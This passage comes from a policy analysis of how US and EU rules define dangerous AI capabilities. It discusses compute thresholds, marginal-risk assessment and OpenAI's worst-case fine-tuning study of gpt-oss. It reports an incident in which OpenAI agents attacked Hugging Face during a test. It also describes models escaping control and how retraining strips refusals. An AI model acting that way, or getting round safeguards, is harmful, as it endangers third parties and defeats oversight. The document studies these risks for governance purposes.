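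The interim rule's biology limit could cover specialised models that the definition seems to leave out. A model trained mostly on gene or protein sequences has not learned from broad data, and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The limit suggests that the drafters thought biological models could become dangerous at a much smaller scale.

Regulators like compute because it is easy to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate without much trouble. The number is typically proportional to a simple product:

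Training compute ∝ number of parameters × number of training examples

Doubling a model's parameters and halving its training examples leaves the training compute about the same. Neither number reflects what the examples are about, so a developer that removed every virology paper from the training data could report nearly the same compute as one that added thousands.

The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. In explaining this threshold, it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is, and gives examples of models that could use ten times that much compute but only play chess, transcribe speech or forecast the weather. The guidelines therefore let evidence about what a model can do override the threshold.

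Another criticism is that any fixed limit goes out of date. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises an expert meeting in London in December 2025, describes a tension between compute limits and more efficient algorithms. If a better training method produces the same skill with a tenth of the compute, a model can have that skill and stay below the limit. EU law requires the Commission to change its thresholds when necessary, including to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

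These criticisms are strong when compute is used to define danger, since two models equally able to help an attacker can fall on opposite sides of the limit. They are weaker when compute is used to choose which companies to question first. The US order formally separated these uses by basing its definition on skill and its limit on compute. While the interim conditions applied, however, who had to report depended on the compute limit.

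### Revocation, and a narrower order in 2026

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the revoked order with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and describes a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

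The White House's new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, introduces the term "covered frontier model", based on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, uses a classified set of tests to decide which models pass the threshold. This is again a definition by capability, but it counts only cyber skills and leaves out biological skills and any tendency to escape control.

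Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service points out that models could go unexamined if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

The threshold may also be secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish the skill level that triggers a review. She points to export controls, which have long set public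 limits, such as on encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

Her argument matters for any definition based on skill. A chemist can look up whether a substance is classed as a poison, but if the skill limit is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Outside researchers also can't check whether the limit is related to real attacks.

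### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They put the most advanced models in a special class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general limit in the US order.

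Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This test compares models with one another and does not require any particular skill. A model could meet it through mathematics and translation while knowing almost nothing about pathogens.

A ranking is a poor measure of inherent danger. If a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and several competitors release much better models a year later, the old model may no longer match the most advanced ones, but its instructions will work as well as before. The compute presumption reduces this problem because a model's training compute doesn't fall when competitors improve, but the Commission can raise the compute threshold too.

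The separate definition of "systemic risk" is broader. It covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of how widely people use the models or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

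This definition mixes hazard with exposure, terms that Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed from chemical safety, because it considers how many people use the models. That makes sense in a law about risk to a whole market, but it means that "systemic risk" does not describe an inherent property of a model.

Biological and cyber skills do appear in the law's recitals, the introductory passages that give its reasons. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and loss of control over a model that departs from human intent. These closely resemble the three examples in the US order. The recital also lists factors that influence systemic risk, such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

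The link between the ranking and these specific worries is an assumption. According to *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which would mean that the models to watch for weapons skills are those that are best in general. This is plausible for large models trained on broad data, since a model that is better at reasoning and science will usually be better at virology too. The assumption is less reliable for a mid-sized model whose developer trained it heavily on biology.

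Measuring general ability better wouldn't necessarily help. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, proposes to identify high-impact capabilities from existing benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical method that compresses many test scores into a few numbers. This should rank models more accurately than compute does, but a model that is exceptional in virology and mediocre in most other subjects could still rank as mediocre overall.

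The European Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, and Recital 111 lists what it should consider, including the quality of the training data, the number of users, the level of autonomy and the available tools. Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties also cover open-source models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

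### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Particular skills matter again at this stage because the Code names four specific risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists them as cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

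The chapter divides the sources of such risks into a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances, meaning what its tools, its users' access and its surroundings allow it to do. The ability to break into networks is a capability, a tendency to do so without instructions is a propensity, and a live internet connection is an affordance. All three could contribute to the same attack. A developer that follows this scheme must examine all three, so it does not need to decide which of them makes the model inherently dangerous.

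Chin's own analysis treats "Model with CBRN capabilities" as the hazard, the release of a CBRN agent as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. Chin's reason is that the capabilities are dual-use and may or may not lead to harm, as one would expect of a hazard. But Chin admits that deciding which source of risk to call the hazard is somewhat subjective. Someone worried mainly about a model connected to laboratory equipment might equally well choose the connection.

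According to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission will base enforcement on the reading of the law in its 2025 guidelines, but these aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

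### A virology model under both texts

An imaginary chatbot has 200 billion parameters and was trained using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It has strong virology skills and could guide a beginner through the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. It reliably refuses to do so, and testers have found no harmful tendencies.

The model would have been a dual-use foundation model under the 2023 order, because it is large and general and its skill substantially lowers the barrier to weapons for non-experts. Its refusals don't change this, since the definition disregards such safeguards, and neither does its good behaviour, since the weapons example doesn't depend on behaviour. If the model had only theoretical knowledge, and beginners still failed in the laboratory with its help, its status under the order would be much less clear.

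The definition correctly covers the model's skill, but the company would still have had nothing to report under the interim conditions, because its training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Training the same model took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the AI Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The company can challenge this under Article 52, reproduced on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, by arguing that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A lawyer for the company might cite the model's reliable refusals first.

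That argument would probably fail. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission's guidelines require a challenger to show that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, adds that the burden of proof is on the developer, and that the Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that influences capabilities. Training a model to refuse changes what it will do for a user but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. The wording of Article 52 seems a little more generous to developers than the Commission's reading, so a court might give the refusals more weight.

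The company would have a better chance arguing that its model, despite its skill in virology, is well behind the most advanced models overall. That argument has nothing to do with safety. If it succeeded, the model would leave the class even though it still had the dangerous skill, unless the Commission designated it individually.

If the model stays in the class, its refusals then count as a way of reducing the risk, and the company would have to consider how well they work and how easily someone could remove them. Recital 110 also makes the company's release plans relevant. If the company intends to let anyone download the parameters, a record of refusals on its own website gives little assurance.

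The EU thus considers safeguards only after it has decided which models need attention. This is sensible, because a company should not be able to avoid an inspection of its safeguards by saying that it has them. But the 2023 US order is better as a definition of inherent danger, because it identifies the virology skill directly, while the EU rules cover the model only because it happens to be large. The 2026 US order would not cover the model unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

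### State laws and red lines

US states have mostly followed the pattern of setting scope by compute and describing the danger separately. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of its developer or user. The weapons part concerns a skill that people could use, while the other two concern what the model itself does. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, and so incorporates the idea of marginal risk. New York's RAISE Act also sets its scope by compute.

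Chin describes an official Chinese classification that separates "inherent safety risks", which come from models, algorithms, data and AI systems, from risks in the applications of AI. Cyberspace and real-world risks are in the second group. "Inherent" can therefore refer to where a fault begins, without implying that every harmful skill is an inherent risk.

Proposals for international "red lines", limits that no developer or user should cross, cover both skills and acts. At the London meeting, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed them. The Future Society, which produced the summary, stresses that the suggestions had notable support but not full consensus. Some would restrict skills, by banning the deployment of models that can communicate with one another in hidden codes, or banning any system that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. Others would keep AI systems away from power grids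 or large financial services, limiting their access rather than their skills.

For CBRN weapons, the participants proposed prohibiting an act: AI systems should never produce responses that help malicious people develop such weapons. They suggested technical guardrails to prevent this. The virology model would comply with the rule as long as its refusals held, but the 2023 order would have covered it even then.

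Companies that want to keep a model's medical knowledge can more easily accept a rule about its responses. But in discussing critical infrastructure, participants at the same meeting said that language models are inherently prone to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard) and that no guardrail can stop every one. If they are right, no developer can guarantee that a model with the skill will never give a banned response. A strict ban would then pressure developers to remove the skill as well.

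## The objection that safety is not a property of a model

The London experts who doubted guardrails were thinking of jailbreaks, which developers may one day learn to stop. But in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that even a model with unbreakable safeguards would be open to misuse, because a lot of misuse doesn't break any safeguard. If they are right, the US order of 2023 mistakenly treated danger as a property of the model, and the capability criterion makes the same mistake.

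### An email that could come from anyone

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email might only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, and the same words would be harmless if a colleague sent them with a real document. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link, and the attacker has no reason to show either to the model.

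The general argument has four steps:

1. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on who uses it and for what.
2. The facts that decide which it is are usually outside the request, and an attacker can keep them from the model.
3. The model therefore can't refuse the harmful uses without also refusing harmless ones.
4. So, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without first specifying a context.

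A model that never helped with phishing would have to stop writing emails, which would rule out marketing and much other office work. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times more than false ones did. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise real news stories accurately for a propagandist, who would add the misleading framing afterwards.

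They apply the argument to biology too. In their view, information about making pathogens is already easy to find online, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model might help with some of this, but most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask it would be about synthetic biology in general, so to be sure it never helped one, it would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They conclude that building a model nobody can misuse is like "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

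The first three steps are convincing for email and fairly convincing for routine laboratory work. They also undermine the hope that good values will make a skilled model harmless. A model with excellent values would write the phishing email in good faith, because nothing in the request looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testers shouldn't bother asking whether someone can misuse a model, since "the answer is always yes". Supporters of the capability criterion think much the same about safeguards, so they judge a model by its underlying skill.

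The fourth step goes too far, because the argument assumes a model that has the skill and must judge when to use it. Missing context makes that judgement harder, but it doesn't matter if the model lacks the skill. A model that can't write a coherent sentence can't write a phishing email for anyone, and an inspector could establish this without knowing who the users are. Similarly, a model that lacks virology skills won't guide an attacker through making a virus, at least until somebody retrains it.

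### Exceptions and a correction

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and some other failures. They agree that it makes sense to study the model when the concern is people relying too much on its legal or medical advice. They also allow some exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to produce them. They treat copyrighted text that a model has memorised as another exception.

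The essay originally used a different example, intimate images of people who had not consented. A reader pointed out that a model has no way to verify consent, so it can only avoid such images by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction and added that many developers reasonably choose to do this. Refusing every request for a nude picture is a fairly small loss to honest users, whereas refusing every request for an email would make the product useless.

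This correction is more helpful for biological and cyber skills than the exceptions are. It shows that a developer can sometimes do without the context, if refusing everyone does little harm. Very few people need help making a pathogen spread more easily, while a great many need help with cell culture. A developer could refuse requests about spread and allow those about cell culture, so it doesn't have to choose between helping with everything and refusing all bioengineering. An attacker would still get help with cell culture but would have to find the rest elsewhere.

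### "Not enough" and "irrelevant"

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), agreeing with a number of the essay's points but rejecting its general claim. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and care. He considers it unhelpful to rule out either kind with a blanket statement.

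One reader commented under the essay that its title, and its description of other people's views, confuse the claim that a model's properties are not enough to make it safe with the claim that they can't make it unsafe. Good brakes don't guarantee a safe journey, since the driver may be drunk or the road icy, but a car without brakes is dangerous with any driver on any road. Steps 1 to 3 support the first claim, but a critic of the capability criterion needs the second. Another commenter, who teaches law, pointed out that governments regulate how companies design aircraft and medicines even though people can misuse those too.

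The essay's claim is more qualified than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety depends "to a large extent" on context, and that they don't consider it useless to test models or train them to refuse. On this reading, their position is close to O'Keefe's, and the disagreement is mostly about how often the model is the right place to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think it rarely is, and recommend putting defences where attackers use the output. Email scanners and lists of known malicious websites, for example, already work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

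A later proposal, *Position* (2026), would act on the model without requiring it to judge anyone's intentions. It argues that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Capability control means setting hard limits on what a system can do, even when someone tries to get around them. The paper describes three layers of control, which act on the training data, on the model's parameters or internal workings, and on inputs, outputs and actions after release. Only the last layer deals with individual requests. Each layer fails in its own ways, so the paper recommends combining them. It also identifies two unsolved problems: much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful skill.

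### Textbooks, search engines and biologists

A common complaint about the capability criterion is that it covers far too much. A virology textbook contains dangerous knowledge, a search engine can find more of it, and a trained biologist knows how to apply it. If having such knowledge is enough to make something inherently dangerous, the criterion also applies to university libraries.

The best answer uses the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned into a method. Their question was how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the method's six steps. An imaginary open-weight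 model with a good knowledge of virology can illustrate them:

1. Specify the threat. Suppose a small group with some laboratory training wants to make a known virus and release it in a city.
2. Estimate the existing risk, which here means how far the group would get with textbooks, search engines and the help already on offer.
3. Look at existing defences. Some companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and the city may have vaccines.
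4. Produce evidence of the marginal risk, for instance by comparing people who have both the model and a search engine with similar people who have only the search engine.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as whether volunteers in a trial resemble real attackers.

These steps explain why a textbook doesn't qualify. The group in the example already has textbooks, so another copy adds almost nothing. A model that only repeats textbooks would fail the capability criterion for the same reason. A biologist is a harder case, because one who joined the plot would probably help more than any book. But the plotters would have to find a biologist who was willing, and anyone they asked might go to the police.

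Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly measured the marginal risk. The studies covered different steps of a risk assessment, which helps explain why their conclusions conflicted. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the framework showed low marginal risk for open-weight models that find software vulnerabilities, but substantial marginal risk for intimate images made without consent. Their essay also discusses an OpenAI study of biological threats, which compared what people could find with a language model and with the internet. They thought it was much better than earlier studies with no such comparison. But it measured only a few hours of searching for information, and an attacker also needs a laboratory, chemicals and equipment.

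The method has limits as a way to define danger. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) observes that the method sets out steps without exact criteria for the assessment, so two people could complete all six steps and still disagree about whether the added risk is "material". The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Suppose two companies release identical models a month apart, and both models would greatly help an attacker. If the baseline includes existing models, the first model adds a large risk and the second adds hardly any. That might be the right answer for someone deciding whether to block the second release, but it can't be right for inherent danger, because the models are identical.

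Small improvements between models cause a similar problem. If each of ten successive models helped an attacker 5% more than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the last would help about 63% more than the model that preceded the first. A definition of inherent danger should therefore use as its baseline what an attacker could do without any comparable AI, with resources such as textbooks, search engines and ordinary software. A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that even if the internet already offers the same harmful help, a company isn't obliged to make its product equally unsafe.

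### The same skill for vaccines and for weapons

Chemists call explosives hazardous even though they are useful, so the usefulness of a biological skill doesn't rule out calling it dangerous. The more serious dual-use objection is that growing cells takes the same skill whether the cells are for a vaccine or a weapon. If there is no separate skill of making weapons, "dangerous capability" may be just another name for being good at biology, and no evaluator could pick out the dangerous part.

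The skills needed for legitimate and harmful work overlap heavily but not completely. A vaccine developer has little need for advice on releasing a virus in a crowded building, or on getting a suspicious order past a DNA company. The overlap is greater in cybersecurity, since finding a flaw is the first step towards fixing or exploiting it. Defenders often write attack code to prove that a flaw is real. Narayanan and Kapoor report that security specialists have generally concluded it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them.

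When a skill has both harmless and harmful uses, the practical difficulty is telling the users apart. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless or harmful, and proposes verifying users outside the conversation. Many safety systems guess the context from the request, so an attacker only has to invent a good story. Proof that someone works at a research institute, or an identity check like those banks use, is harder to fake.

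Checking users' identities meets the objection that the model lacks context, because the company can supply the context instead. But the company checks identities because the model would be dangerous if anyone could use it, so the checks don't show that the skill itself is harmless. Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber skills, to a few large technology companies, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. Nobody can check who uses an open-weight model, because users can run it on private computers, where the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers.

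### One model before and after a defence

The remaining objection is that danger falls as defences improve, and an inherent property shouldn't change because of events elsewhere. Suppose an open-weight model is very good at finding and exploiting one type of flaw in the software that hospital staff use to log in from home, and nobody changes the model after training. In the first year, most of the country's 1,000 hospitals use software with this type of flaw. By the third year, the software makers have rewritten their programs to make such flaws impossible, and nearly every hospital has installed the new version.

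| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with vulnerable software | 900 | 40 |
| Hospitals a criminal gang could break into without the model | 50 | 5 |
| Hospitals the gang could break into with the model | 600 | 25 |
| Hospitals added by the model | 550 | 20 |
| Old test machines the model can break into, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |

The last row measures the model's skill on the same machines each time, and that skill hasn't changed. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation, the hazard is constant while the vulnerability has fallen. This fully answers the objection for anyone who uses "inherent danger" to mean only hazard.

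The capability criterion, though, also requires that the skill make mass harm materially easier. In the first year it clearly does, because the gang could shut down more than half the country's hospitals. In the third year, shutting down 20 extra hospitals would still be a serious crime, but the model would probably not meet the criterion. The model itself has not changed, so the objection is partly right, and the criterion's supporters should admit that it depends on the state of the world.

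Evaluators could always judge the model against the defences of its first year, much as laboratories test a poison under standard conditions. The result would then never change, but it would become less useful over time. Decades later, people would still have to call the model dangerous because it could break into obsolete machines. A better solution is to date the claim by saying that the model is inherently dangerous given the defences of its first year.

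A claim tied to a date can still use the word "inherent", because the hospitals' software differs from the kind of context that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. In the phishing example, harm depends on facts that change from one conversation to the next, such as who is asking and what is in the attachment. The hospitals' weakness in the first year is the same for every user, so moving the model to another company or giving it to another gang wouldn't make it less dangerous. Anyone who copied it that year would have the means to break into 600 hospitals, and the danger would last until hundreds of separate institutions had updated their software.

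That can take a long time. In the spring of 2026, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos had found were still unpatched. This resembles the first year of the example, although attackers could not use every unpatched flaw to cause serious harm. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) argues that the model has given attackers an advantage, and he treats how long that advantage lasts as part of the problem.

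The example also makes defence look easier than it usually is. The imaginary software makers removed a whole type of flaw, but an ordinary patch fixes only the flaws that somebody has found, so a skilled model could find others. Defences against biological attacks are slow, since even a good vaccine takes time to test, make and distribute. Some measures are worth taking anyway. A reader of the 2024 essay suggested better ventilation in buildings, which would help against engineered viruses and seems justified by ordinary ones alone.

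### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about the models of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have returned to the subject since models became much better at cyberattacks. In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* asks whether AI is a normal technology. By their account, Thompson worries that models gain dangerous abilities even their developers didn't expect, and he thinks this could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

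Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that the risks of misuse are real. They usually argue that new technology spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work, but they grant that attackers don't have to wait for those changes. In their view, how much harm results depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. They doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce, because AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. So they would put most of the effort into resilience, and use any delay before a model's release to give defenders more time.

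They were more worried by September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* calls cyberattacks an urgent risk, partly because agents can carry them out on their own. They consider it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence. They aren't certain, but they think the evidence already justifies urgent action. They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and that they trusted companies to take basic precautions. They underestimated how fast models could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to "jaggedness", the unevenness of a model's abilities across fields. This unevenness is also a reason to test for specific skills rather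 than rely on a ranking of general ability like the one in EU law.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not given up the context criterion. *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays, still includes the 2024 essay among the foundational ones. In the September essay, they maintain that neither aligning a model nor controlling it from outside will stop malicious users, so society needs defences further downstream. Their new concern about cyberattacks does not contradict the low marginal risk they reported in 2024, since Kapoor and colleagues had said that the risk would change as models and defences did.

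But their reasons for the new concern are hard to reconcile with the title of the 2024 essay. Criminals had the same motives in 2026 as in 2024, and many of the same weak networks to attack. The main change was that the models had become more capable. If more capable models can turn a low risk into an urgent one, then a model's skill is a large part of the danger, even if the best response is to fix the networks. A supporter of the capability criterion could agree with nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor now recommend on cyberattacks, but would still disagree with them about restricting the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would gain a few months at most and would mainly burden people who have done nothing wrong.

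## Open-weight experiments: how easily a skill is brought out, and whether it can be left out

If a model's skill is a large part of the danger, someone has to be able to tell whether a model has it. This can be hard because a model that refuses every question about pathogens may look just like one that knows nothing about them. The capability criterion counts the model that refuses as dangerous if someone can easily end its refusals, but doesn't count the one that lacks the knowledge. Open-weight models are best for studying this difference because researchers can retrain them and see which skills appear.

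### What it takes for a model to have a skill

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model can do a thing if it would reliably succeed were it to try. The word "reliably" rules out luck. A program that prints random words will eventually print a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

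By "trying" they mean only that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task. They test this by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. If the user had told it to print 57 whatever the question, its answer wouldn't change with the numbers, so the correct answer would be no evidence that it can add.

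To count as having a skill on this account, a model needs to succeed only under some suitable conditions, such as a particular wording of the request. Training a model to refuse therefore usually leaves its skill intact, because it changes how often the model tries, not what would happen if it did. Harding and Sharadin treat outside filters similarly. Someone facing a vase in thick bubble wrap can't break it at that moment, but still has the general ability to do so. A model behind a perfect filter likewise keeps its general ability, although the product as a whole lacks it.

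The account leads to sensible conclusions about the two imaginary systems from the start of this report. The skilled system can guide an attack but tries only when a user asks in the right way, while the hostile system tries constantly but lacks the ability.

It has more trouble with a refusal so thorough that no request could get past it. Harding and Sharadin concede that we would probably want to say training had removed the ability in this case, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. Nobody has built such a refusal, and for an open-weight model it would have to survive retraining as well as clever requests.

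They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. A model that can't write malicious software by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some. They leave the relation between the two for later work. But the capability criterion's fourth premise, that the skill makes mass harm materially easier, is about what a person can do with the model.

### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

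Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between retraining an old model and training a new one starting from the old one's parameters. This seems to support the objection that a retrained model's danger shouldn't be attributed to the original. But they add that if a model succeeds after very little further training, compared with what it took to build, its success is indirect evidence that the original already had the skill. They suggest that the difficulty of eliciting a skill could be measured by the computing power the retraining needs.

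The content of the extra training matters as well as the amount. If someone retrains a model on thousands of virology papers and it then answers questions about viruses, it may have learned the answers from those papers. But it must have learned them earlier if the retraining had nothing to do with viruses.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a model with a safeguard designed to suppress knowledge related to biological threats and trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working. They gave the same text to models that had seen little or none of the threat-related material in their original training, and those models' scores on that material didn't improve. The Wikipedia text had elicited knowledge the first model already had, while teaching it little or no biology.

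This is a fairly good test of whether the model already had a skill, which matters under the capability criterion but not under the "could easily modify" clause in the 2023 US executive order.

### Easy for whom?

The money, time and expertise needed to elicit a skill don't always increase together. Rewording a request costs nothing, but it may take ingenuity. Retraining a small model may cost very little, but it takes some engineering knowledge. A large training project takes money and a specialised team.

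Only one person needs to know how to remove an open-weight model's refusals, because everyone else can download the version that person publishes. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. An evaluator who asks whether a typical user could retrain the model therefore overlooks the more skilled person who could do it for them.

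A skill can reasonably be called easily elicited if someone with ordinary technical training could bring it out within days on a hobbyist's budget, or if anyone could download a copy of the model with the refusals already removed. A skill that takes a million dollars and a team of specialists to bring out would not qualify. If the team then published its model, the skill would be easily elicited in the published model, but this would be weak evidence about the original. The boundary is vague and moves as computing gets cheaper, so a claim that a skill is easily elicited needs a date, as does a claim about defences.

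### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They thought other developers' tests were seriously flawed because those tests measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would change that version first.

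The study examined how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models and whether it advanced the frontier in biology or cyberattacks. It also examined how much a stronger effort at elicitation could add, and how easily someone outside the company could make that effort. The imagined attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's team played this attacker by removing the model's refusals and training versions of it to be as capable as possible in each field.

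The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get otherwise.

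The biology results show that testing the released model can understate what it could do after retraining. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. On the more practical task of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the retrained model still fell short of human experts, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

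The retrained model beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran further tests with OpenAI, and the two models were about equal on average on those. The retrained model scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but the researchers hadn't retrained its competitors, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

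Retraining barely improved cyber skills. The team used "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level contests rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also built five simulated networks that it expected a security professional to be able to break into. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed on all five. They failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing their time badly, misusing their tools or giving up too soon on promising approaches.

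An attacker could also retry failed problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would take 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional contests at least once. This might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but much less so against a live network, where hundreds of failed attempts could expose the intruder.

Comparing biology with cyber helps clarify what "elicit" means. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from ending its refusals and helping it use a web browser better, so much of the skill was already in the model or on the internet. In cyber, the model had little skill and nothing was holding that skill back, since it had never refused the tests and browsing hardly helped.

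Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release posed little marginal risk, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that answer, though the researchers seem to have tried seriously to get the opposite one. They acknowledge that they had little training data and only basic software tools, and that most of their tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Their conclusion also depends on a baseline that included other recent AI models, and they warn that this can hide a gradual rise in danger over a series of releases.

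For the capability criterion, the study gives a fairly clear negative result about gpt-oss. Even an attacker with a million dollars apparently couldn't raise it above the level of a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold. The result doesn't carry over to later models. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released the month before, as High in biology, and the authors expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

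### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

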